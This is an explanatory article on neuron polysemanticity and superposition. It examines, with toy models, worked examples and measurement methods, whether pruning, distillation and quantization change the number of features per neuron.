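# How Pruning, Distillation and Quantization Affect Neuron Polysemanticity

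## Neurons, features and the three ways of shrinking a network

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned often start with single neurons and look for the inputs that raise a neuron's output most. Sometimes those inputs have an obvious theme, such as curved edges or dogs' heads, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are a serious obstacle to explaining a network one neuron at a time.

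Developers also shrink networks to make them run faster and on less hardware. They can prune a network by removing neurons or individual weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. They can distill it by training a second, usually smaller network to copy its outputs. Or they can quantize it by storing each weight in fewer bits. Any of these methods might change how many features an average neuron responds to. This matters in practice because the people who inspect a model's neurons may be looking at a different version from the one its users get.

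Shrinking a network could plausibly make its neurons more or less polysemantic. With fewer neurons, each one may end up with more features. But a smaller network may also lose some features altogether, and removing weights cuts some of the connections through which a feature reaches a neuron. Rounding the weights leaves every neuron in place but can still strengthen or erase a weak connection.

### Neurons and features

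A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, measured after the layer applies a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate separately. One common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image, a neuron is one channel, the output of one filter at every position.

Individual coordinates are worth studying because of the activation function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If you apply an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, you get an identical model with different coordinates, so no coordinate is special. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on particular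 coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for those coordinates. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector that its layers read from and add to, has no such coordinates. Measurements taken there can reveal a good deal about features, but they can't show how many features there are per neuron.

Features are harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes properties that a network uses but humans have not discovered. They prefer the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024),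 instead defines features as units of representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors.

For most purposes, a feature can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that a network represents, such as "dog's ear" or "text in French". Features per neuron is the average number of features that substantially affect a neuron's activation. This number depends on how finely one divides the features and what counts as a substantial effect, so comparing a network with its compressed version is fair only if both choices stay fixed.

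### A neuron for cats and cars

One much-discussed polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in the layer "mixed4e" of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* (2017) examines it by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. A single run produces one picture, which can wrongly suggest that the neuron responds to a single theme. The article therefore generates a set of pictures, with an added term that favors differences between them. For unit 55, the set contains cats, foxes and cars.

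Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that the same neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs, and to the shiny fronts of cars, and ruled out the possibility that it detects some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. They also explain why such neurons are troublesome. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

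Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI language model, that reacts strongly to commas in lists, diminutive adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects some figures on how common polysemantic neurons are. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 explanations, under 2 percent, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation. This doesn't show that the other 98 percent are polysemantic, since a neuron may also have no discernible pattern or follow one concept that the investigator does not recognize. A comment on the post gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. To someone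 who has not studied thermodynamics, it would seem to respond to warmth and, for no good reason, to the mixing of gases. Geva and colleagues came closer to counting features per neuron in a 2020 study that the post also cites, finding about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

### Superposition is one cause among several

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes some interference, which is the error that one feature adds to the reading of another. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained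 on synthetic data.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a network would gain from this, using an example with two features and a single number to store them. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Both features are then misread, so the expected total error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature exactly and ignores the second, the expected error is p. For features that occur on one input in a hundred, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, fifty times as much, and this ratio grows as the features become rarer.

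Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though the literature often conflates them. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is a claim about how many features a layer represents and at what angles. Shi and colleagues point out that if two neurons each represent one feature, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. The number of features per neuron doubles from one to two without any superposition.

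Trained networks could arrive at something like this in several ways:

- A layer may compute with mixtures. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying x by y, which a layer of ReLU neurons can do by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and taking the difference. The neurons then respond to both x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions.
- The pressure to keep features on separate neurons may be too weak. If two features rarely occur together, a network seldom pays for mixing them, and random noise in training can outweigh the small penalty.
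- Noise added on purpose may spread features out. Bereska and Gavves describe the hypothesis that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, leads a network to keep each feature on several neurons as insurance, so that each neuron carries a share of several features.

It is unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from these causes. The Alignment Forum post acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration in a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial part. The distinction still matters for compression, because an operation that changes how features line up with neurons can change the number of features per neuron without changing superposition. Removing duplicate copies of a feature may do the same. A measured change in either is therefore weak evidence about the other.

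### Four operations on one small layer

Pruning comes in two kinds, which affect neurons quite differently, so the three ways of shrinking a network amount to four operations. An invented layer with four inputs and three neurons shows what each of them does. Suppose that each input carries one feature of an image. The layer has twelve weights:

| | Cat's face | Car front | Dog's ear | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
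| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

We count a feature as substantially affecting a neuron if its weight is at least 0.25 in absolute value. Neuron 1 then has two features, neuron 2 has three and neuron 3 has one, an average of two per neuron.

**Structured pruning** deletes whole neurons. A simple rule, magnitude pruning, picks the neuron whose weights are smallest in absolute size, which here is neuron 3. Deleting it removes its row of weights and the weights in the next layer that multiply its output, so the layer now has two neurons and eight weights. The average rises to 2.5 features per neuron because the deleted neuron happened to be the one with the fewest features, while the remaining two neurons are unchanged.

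**Unstructured pruning** sets individual weights to zero and keeps every neuron. In this example, pruning the smallest half of the weights removes the three of size 0.1 and the three of size 0.2. The average number of inputs connected to a neuron falls from four to two. The number of features per neuron stays at two because none of the removed weights was large enough to count toward that number.

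After either kind of pruning, a developer may train the remaining weights further to recover accuracy, or use the network as it is. This choice matters for interpretation because retraining can change the weights of the neurons that remain in a pruned layer, which otherwise stay as pruning left them.

"Structured" can also describe methods that place zeros in a regular pattern, because processors have difficulty exploiting zeros scattered at random. ISTA-DASLab's *Kimi-K2.5-P48-NVFP4-W4A4-Preview*, a compressed language model from an Austrian research group, combines 4-bit weights with what its makers call 4:8 structured sparsity, in which four of every eight weights are zero. This pattern removes weights but leaves the neurons, so it belongs with unstructured pruning when counting features per neuron.

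In **distillation**, a developer leaves the original layer unchanged and trains a new network, the student, to match the outputs of the original network, the teacher. The student's layer might have two neurons and eight weights of its own, which usually start at random values.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form. A classifier produces a score zᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

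qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, which hides what they have learned about the others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network will rarely take a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to take one for a carrot. A higher temperature makes such differences easier to see. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 at T = 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 3.

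The student trains on a weighted combination of two errors, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) also sets out:

L = λ · T² · H(p⁽ᵀ⁾, q⁽ᵀ⁾) + (1 − λ) · H(y, q⁽¹⁾)

H is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a predicted distribution is from its target. The first term compares the student's softened probabilities q with the teacher's softened probabilities p. The second compares the student's ordinary probabilities with the correct label y. The gradients from the softened targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps changes in temperature from altering the balance between the terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels. After training, the student returns to a temperature of 1.

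On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The distillation loss has no term for the teacher's hidden neurons, so a student can match the teacher's outputs closely but divide its features among its neurons quite differently.

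**Quantization** keeps every neuron and rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. With b bits per weight, the grid has at most 2ᵇ points, so a 4-bit format has at most 16. The computer stores the number of each weight's grid point, along with a scale that converts it back into an approximate weight. Suppose the grid for the small layer runs from −0.9 to 0.9 in steps of 0.3, which gives seven values and fits in 3 bits. The three weights of size 0.1 become zero, and the three of size 0.2 grow to 0.3, which puts them over the threshold. The average number of features per neuron rises from two to three. With steps of 0.5 instead, all six small weights become zero, so the rounding acts as pruning and the average stays at two.

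Developers can quantize a network after training (post-training quantization) or train it to adapt to the rounding (quantization-aware training). *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes how the second method works. The model computes its outputs with the rounded weights, but the training algorithm ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust the weights. This is necessary because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope would not indicate which way to adjust them.

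| Operation | Neurons | Weights | Bits per weight | Features per neuron | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 3 | 12 | 16 | 2 | – |
| Structured pruning | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2.5 | Optional, afterwards |
| Unstructured pruning | 3 | 12, of which 6 are zero | 16 | 2 | Optional, afterwards |
| Distillation | 2 (free choice) | 8, all new | 16 | Depends on training | The method itself |
| Quantization, steps of 0.3 | 3 | 12, of which 3 are zero | 3 | 3 | None, or training with rounding |

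The numbers in the features column depend on the weights and the threshold, both of which are made up. In a real network, the inputs to a hidden layer are themselves mixtures of features, so counting features from the weights is harder.

### Why developers compress, and how common 4-bit weights are

Training a network can take months on as much hardware as a company can gather, but a service with many users has to answer quickly and with little computation. Hinton and colleagues gave this as the reason for distillation in 2015, and the need has grown as models have become larger. According to Red Hat's documentation for the quantized language model *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), reducing each weight from 16 to 4 bits saves about 75 percent of both graphics memory and disk space.

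By 2026, large open-weight models commonly use 4-bit weights. Kimi (2026), the model team at the Chinese company Moonshot, released Kimi K3 with weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and applied the rounding during training from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) onward. The Kimi model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. MXFP4 also stores one 8-bit scale for every block of 32 weights (*QATFactory*, 2026), so the total is about 1.5 terabytes if every weight is in that format. An earlier model in the family, K2 Thinking, already had 4-bit integer weights, which Kimi said reduced delay and memory use.

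Other developers quantize selectively. Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text through only a few of them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* documentation lists 4-bit weights for that model's experts and 8-bit weights for everything else. Like OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, *InfiX-V1* quantizes only the routed experts, since these hold most of the parameters and account for most of the memory traffic when the model generates text. The experts also contain most of the neurons, in the strict sense of coordinates with an activation function, so selective quantization mainly rounds weights in the layers where polysemanticity is at issue.

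The version that users reach can also differ from the one the developer published. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released its own quantized copy of Kimi K3, in another 4-bit format, for companies that serve the model on NVIDIA's processors. None of this documentation gives the share of all AI use that runs on 4-bit weights, and it covers only open-weight models. Serving tends to stop at 4 bits for at least one practical reason. *QUASAR* (2026), a paper on quantization-aware training, reports that 3-bit and 2-bit integer weights still lack dedicated fast software for running them.

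## Why compression could raise or lower the number of features per neuron

A smaller network may fit more features into each neuron or drop some features, depending on how important each feature is and how much it interferes with the others.

### A toy model of superposition

The small networks in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct it. The input x has n values, one per feature. A matrix W turns it into a shorter list, h = Wx, with m values, and the transpose of the same matrix turns it back:

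x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and a column of zeros means the network does not represent that feature. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions, which cause the interference. The bias b shifts each reading by a fixed amount before the ReLU.

What the network learns depends on two properties of the data. Feature sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. A feature that is present has a random value between 0 and 1. Importance, Iᵢ, sets how heavily errors on feature i count in training:

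L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A feature's importance represents how useful it is on a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds. Dropping a feature hurts performance more when the feature is important, but sparse features can share a neuron with little interference because they are rarely active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network, with two dimensions, on five features of differing importance, and changed only how often the features occurred. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

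The pentagon shows how sharing causes interference. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighboring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81. Suppose every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Going around the pentagon, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves two false ones of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would lower the correct reading to 0.69. As a compromise, the trained networks have a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions to compensate for it.

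The pentagon gives inaccurate readings when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gets 0.62. If each feature is present on one input in ten, two or more occur together on about 8 percent of inputs. If each is present on half of the inputs, this rises to 81 percent, and the pentagon stores the features poorly.

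The two hidden values in this model have no activation function, so they are not neurons. If we treated them as neurons and again counted weights of at least 0.25 as substantial, one would respond to all five features and the other to four. The average would be 4.5 features per neuron, compared with 2.5 features per dimension, because four of the five features use both neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version that does have neurons, with ten features and a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. When features were present on at least half of the inputs, each neuron had a single feature. When they were present on 20 to 50 percent, three neurons still had one feature each and the other two shared three features. Below about 10 percent, every neuron was polysemantic. In the sparsest data, each feature used its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs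 to four of them, so a network that keeps all ten features this way has four features per neuron.

### The packing argument

The case for expecting more polysemantic neurons after compression rests on three premises:

1. Compression leaves the network with fewer neurons.
2. The compressed network still represents every feature that the original did.
3. Each feature still affects as many neurons as before.

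If all three hold, each remaining neuron must on average have more features. This is a matter of counting the pairs in which a feature substantially affects a neuron:

features per neuron = (number of features × neurons per feature) / number of neurons

A layer with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, in which each feature affects one neuron, averages two features per neuron. If compression cuts the layer to 250 neurons and all the features remain, the average rises to four. If only 400 features remain, the average falls to 1.6, and if 500 remain, it stays at two. In general, if each feature affects as many neurons as before, the average rises only when the layer keeps a larger share of its features than of its neurons.

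Unstructured pruning and quantization keep every neuron, so the first premise is false for them. They can change the average number of features per neuron only by changing how many features the layer represents or how many neurons each feature affects.

The number of neurons each feature uses can matter more than the ratio of features to neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, when they penalized the fourth power of each error, every feature used five to seven neurons and every neuron served 10 to 12 features, not just the two that the ratio of 100 to 50 suggests. With the usual squared error, the network served half of the features and dropped the rest.

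The premise that every feature survives therefore depends partly on the training loss. A fourth-power loss penalizes one large error far more than several small ones, so dropping a feature entirely adds a lot to the loss. The network that kept all 100 features lost accuracy by doing so, since its outputs averaged only about 81 percent of the correct slope.

### Do the features stay?

The toy model gives a reason to doubt that shrinking a network changes the number of features per neuron. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Halving the dimensions should then halve the number of features, leaving the number per dimension unchanged. Over a wide range of feature sparsity, the networks settled on two features per dimension, pointing in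 opposite directions.

This pattern holds when there are many more features than dimensions. Such a network is already full, meaning that adding another feature would do more harm through interference than good, so when it loses dimensions it has to drop features. A network that is not yet full can pack its features more tightly instead. The packing argument is therefore more plausible the fewer features a network has relative to its size. Large language models may well be full already, because text has an enormous number of rare features, but nobody has a complete list of those features to confirm this.

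There is also a theoretical reason to expect losses in layers that compute new features rather than store existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose theorem Shi and colleagues review, studied a family of tasks that combine pairs of yes-or-no features. They showed that a network design of fixed depth and precision that can handle every task in the family can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features with m neurons per layer. Halving the width reduces this limit to a little more than a quarter of its original value, so the limit on features *per neuron* also falls, which is the opposite of what the packing argument implies. However, a network trained for only one of these tasks may need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues caution that applying the theorem to pruning or distillation would require showing that the model meets its assumptions.

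Features can also merge. When two features tend to occur together and the toy network can't represent both separately, it stores their combined direction and loses the difference between them. For example, "fur" and "pointed ears" might become something like "furry animal". A neuron with the merged feature still responds to both original properties, so a researcher using a fixed list of features would count two, although the network now has one.

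### Which features a smaller network drops

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension devoted to that feature alone. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, ½ if the feature shares a dimension with one other feature pointing the opposite way, and 0 if the network doesn't represent the feature. The capacities in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions.

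The best allocation gives capacity to the features where it reduces the loss most. Among features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for each, since otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one to another. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if the last bit of capacity it receives still reduces the loss by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

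Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and its capacity is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is higher the more rarely they occur, and λ is whatever threshold makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The formula applies when k is greater than 3. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above λ, and the network ignores it if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1).

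To see what compression would do, take six invented features with k = 11, which corresponds to features present on about one input in six. With four dimensions, λ comes out at 10. With two, it rises to 20:

| Importance | Capacity with four dimensions | Capacity with two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

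The smaller network drops the two least important features and makes the second most important one share a dimension. It keeps four of the six features with half the dimensions, so the average rises from 1.5 to 2 features per dimension. For common features, with a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing never helps, so each network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, and the average stays at one.

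Capacity describes dimensions, so it doesn't fully determine how many features each neuron mixes. Scherlis and colleagues show that a network that uses its whole capacity budget divides its features into blocks, and that features interfere only within a block. When the blocks are small, suitably aligned neurons each mix only a few features, but neurons in one large block mix many. Their model always formed one large block, while Elhage and colleagues' model often formed small ones. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Spectral Superposition* that using all the capacity in Elhage and colleagues' model forces features into such separate groups. Two networks with equal numbers of features and dimensions can therefore differ widely in features per neuron.

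All of this describes the best solution for a network of a given size. Deleting neurons from a trained network probably won't reach that solution without retraining.

### Spare capacity weakens the link

If a trained network has more neurons or weights than it needs, a developer can remove some without forcing features to share neurons. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, measured this spare capacity in small image classifiers of different widths by removing the smallest weights in each layer, 2 percent at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5 percent.

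Residual networks, a type of convolutional network with connections that skip layers, needed 53 to 55 percent of their weights at every width from a tenth of the default to twice the default. In simpler, fully connected networks, the share fell as width increased, from 71 percent at the narrowest width to 43 percent at the default and 32 percent at five times the default. But the widest network still needed about 620,000 weights, even though a network of the default width could do the same task with 115,000.

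So networks of every size have spare capacity, and training tends to spread a solution over much of that capacity. Schoots and colleagues suggest that wider networks might use the extra weights to keep features on separate neurons, but they leave this open. Their measurements also can't show how many *neurons* a network can spare. A layer can lose half of its weights while still using every neuron, and a 5 percent fall in accuracy may hide the loss of features that matter for only a few images.

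Slack among neurons could take the form of duplicate features, among others. If each of 1,000 features affects two of 1,000 neurons, there are on average two features per neuron. If a developer manages to remove 500 neurons and leave one copy of every feature, the remaining neurons are no more polysemantic. They still average two features each, because each feature now uses one neuron instead of two. If the developer instead removes 500 neurons at random, about a quarter of the features lose both copies. The average again stays at two, but it rises to 2.5 if retraining restores each lost feature on one of the remaining neurons.

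Training can encourage this kind of redundancy. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) analyzes dropout as noise that erases a share D of the neurons in each layer. A code without redundancy loses that share of its information at every layer, so only (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity remains after N layers. With error correction, a network can carry about 1 − D of the capacity through all the layers. For 10 percent dropout and ten layers, about 35 percent of the capacity remains without redundancy, compared with about 90 percent with error correction. Since dropout resembles random, temporary structured pruning, a network trained with it should lose relatively few features when a developer permanently deletes neurons.

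### Polysemantic neurons by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can arise without the shortage of neurons that the packing argument assumes, even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Before training, a network has random weights, so by chance each feature is linked to some neuron a little more strongly than to the others. If there is pressure to use few neurons for each feature, for example from a penalty on activations, training strengthens the strongest link. Two unrelated features whose strongest initial links are to the same neuron may then both end up there.

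A rough calculation suggests that narrower networks have more accidental polysemanticity. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that both features of a pair start out strongest on the same one of m neurons is 1/m. In a network like the toy model, about half of these collisions should last, namely those in which the two features push the hidden value in opposite directions. Each feature then causes only a negative reading of the other, which the final ReLU removes, so separating them would not reduce the loss. The expected number of lasting collisions is about n(n − 1)/(4m). For 100 features, that is about 2.5 with 1,000 neurons and about 5 with 500. Halving the number of neurons doubles the expected number of lasting collisions and quadruples the share of neurons affected, even though neurons far outnumber features in both cases.

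The calculation assumes that the two features rarely occur together and that the network starts from random weights. A student starts this way, but a pruned or quantized network inherits any accidental mixtures that formed when the original was trained. Accidental mixing therefore tends to slightly raise the number of features per neuron in narrower students, but it gives no reason to expect new mixtures from pruning or rounding.

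### What to expect from each operation

Without retraining, structured pruning should change the average number of features per neuron in the pruned layer only because of which neurons are deleted. With retraining, the remaining neurons should each come to represent more features on average, as long as the network has the capacity to recover lost features. As more neurons are removed, this rise should level off or reverse, because the network runs out of capacity and loses features at least as fast as it loses neurons. A steady rise down to very small networks would support the simple form of the packing argument.

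Unstructured pruning should leave the number of features per neuron roughly flat at first, then lower it once it starts to cut important connections. Without retraining, a neuron can still gain a feature if pruning removes an input that was cancelling another. For example, if a neuron receives "cat" with a weight of 0.5 through one input and −0.4 through another, the two nearly cancel, and removing the second makes the neuron respond to cats. Such cases would have to be common to outweigh the features that neurons lose.

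Distillation should give the least uniform results, because the student's neurons are not derived directly from the teacher's. A student as wide as its teacher has no obvious reason to be more or less polysemantic. A narrower student should have more features per neuron if the teacher had unused capacity, and about as many if it did not. A student trained on soft targets may be somewhat more polysemantic than a network of the same size trained on labels alone, because soft targets make it useful to represent features that only distinguish one wrong answer from another. In the terms of Scherlis and colleagues, this raises the importance of minor features, so more of them should get a fraction of a dimension.

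Quantization should have little effect at moderate bit-widths, because it doesn't force features to share fewer neurons, and weights that cross the threshold in opposite directions should partly cancel out. Coarse rounding of the activations doesn't by itself create a shortage of capacity either. A neuron with 16 possible values can hold 4 bits, so 500 neurons can hold 2,000 bits, while specifying which 10 of 1,000 features are present takes only about 78 bits. At very low bit-widths, where rounding acts as pruning, features per neuron should fall. A large rise at 8 or 4 bits without retraining would be hard to explain by packing.

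## How features per neuron are measured before and after compression

To test these predictions, researchers have to count features per neuron in the same way before and after compression. This is hard mainly because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. Researchers either create data whose features they know or use a substitute for the list, such as human labels, clusters of similar inputs, or directions learned by a second network. Some of these substitutes can't detect a change in features per neuron.

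### Networks with known features

With synthetic data, the researcher decides what the features are. Plettscher, in *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hagen, generates random feature values, squeezes them into a shorter input with a small encoder network, and trains another network on that input. Because both the features and the encoder are known, it is possible to calculate how much a neuron's activation n changes when feature i changes slightly. This is the neuron's sensitivity to the feature:

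sᵢ = |∂n/∂fᵢ|

The absolute value means that a feature that lowers the activation counts as much as one that raises it.

Plettscher weighs three ways of turning a neuron's sensitivities into a single score. One is to count the sensitivities above a threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold, and a feature just above it counts as much as one far above it. Another is to divide each sensitivity by their sum, which gives shares pᵢ, and to compute the entropy of the shares:

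H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is higher when the neuron's sensitivity is spread more evenly over more features. The thesis settles on dividing the sum of the sensitivities by the largest one:

P = Σᵢ sᵢ / maxⱼ sⱼ

A neuron that is equally sensitive to three features and insensitive to all others scores 3, so the score can be read as a number of features. It needs no threshold, but very different neurons can have the same score. For example, a neuron with two sensitivities of 1 scores 2, as does a neuron with one sensitivity of 1 and five of 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 would count two features for the first neuron and one for the second, while a threshold of 0.1 would count two and six. Their entropies are 1 bit and about 2.16 bits, which correspond to 2 and about 4.5 equally strong features (2^H, where H is the entropy). The best answer depends on whether a sensitivity of 0.2 matters to the network,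 which no formula can determine.

Plettscher objects to entropy because a neuron with one feature has the same entropy as a neuron with none. Plettscher also suggests rescaling entropies between the lowest and highest values in the network. Rescaling the original and compressed networks separately would hide any shift that affected all neurons equally.

The choice of score can decide whether compression appears to have an effect. In the invented layer with three neurons and four inputs, the size of each weight is an active neuron's sensitivity to that feature. The two scores, averaged over the neurons, are:

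| Version of the layer | Weights of at least 0.25 | Sum divided by largest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2.16 |
| Structured pruning | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Unstructured pruning | 2 | 1.63 |
| Quantization, steps of 0.3 | 3 | 2.11 |

Unstructured pruning doesn't change the count but lowers the other score by a quarter, because the small weights it removes had contributed to the sum. Rounding raises the count by half but barely changes the other score. A study that used only one of these scores could therefore report an effect where a study that used the other found none.

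Dead neurons, which respond to nothing, can also distort the average. They score 0, so a layer with one dead neuron and three that score 2 averages 1.5. Deleting the dead neuron raises the average to 2, although the other neurons have not changed.

In a ReLU network, a neuron's sensitivity to a feature also varies from input to input. Plettscher handles this with integrated gradients, which starts with every feature at 0, raises one feature to 1 in 50 steps, and averages the slope of the neuron's activation along the way. With small enough steps, this average equals the change in activation when that feature appears alone. The method therefore misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if a neuron has a bias of −0.5 and a weight of 0.4 for each of two features, neither feature activates it alone, so both score 0, but together they produce an activation of 0.3. If a neuron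 is already inactive when every feature is 0, the method also misses features that only suppress it.

### How much of a dimension each feature has

Elhage and colleagues measure sharing for each feature instead of each neuron. Their measure, dimensionality, is the same quantity that Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. For feature i, it is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all the features, including i, onto that direction. In the pentagon, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 0.4.

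The 45-degree rotation in Shi and colleagues' example doubles the number of features per neuron but doesn't change dimensionality, which depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. The formula can therefore detect superposition, but it can't show whether neurons have become more polysemantic.

Plettscher adapts the idea to estimate what fraction of the features a network represents. Each neuron divides a total of 1 among the features in proportion to its sensitivities. The shares that each feature receives from all the neurons are added up and capped at 1, and the average over all features is the network's total feature dimensionality. The packing argument assumes that no features disappear, but this measure can't test that assumption because the total can be the same whether features share neurons or are lost. With three neurons and six features, for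 example, the total is 0.5 both when each neuron has two features and when each neuron has one and the other three features are gone.

### Images with labeled concepts

For real images, the usual substitute for a list of features is a list of concepts that people have labeled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several datasets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. Network dissection compares every channel of a convolutional network with every concept:

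1. Run the network on all the images and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
3. Enlarge the activation maps to the size of the labels and mark the regions above that level.
4. Divide the area that is both marked and labeled with the concept by the area that is either marked or labeled.

A channel counts as a concept detector if this last ratio, the overlap, exceeds a threshold. Bau and colleagues set the threshold at 0.04, while *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) uses 0.05. The choice changes the number of detectors, though Bau and colleagues found that it did not change the ranking of networks.

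A channel can pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match. GoogLeNet's neuron for cats and cars would therefore count as a single detector, just like a neuron that responds only to cars. Keeping every match would not solve the problem, because the labels overlap. A pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black", so a neuron that responds to such legs could match three concepts without being polysemantic.

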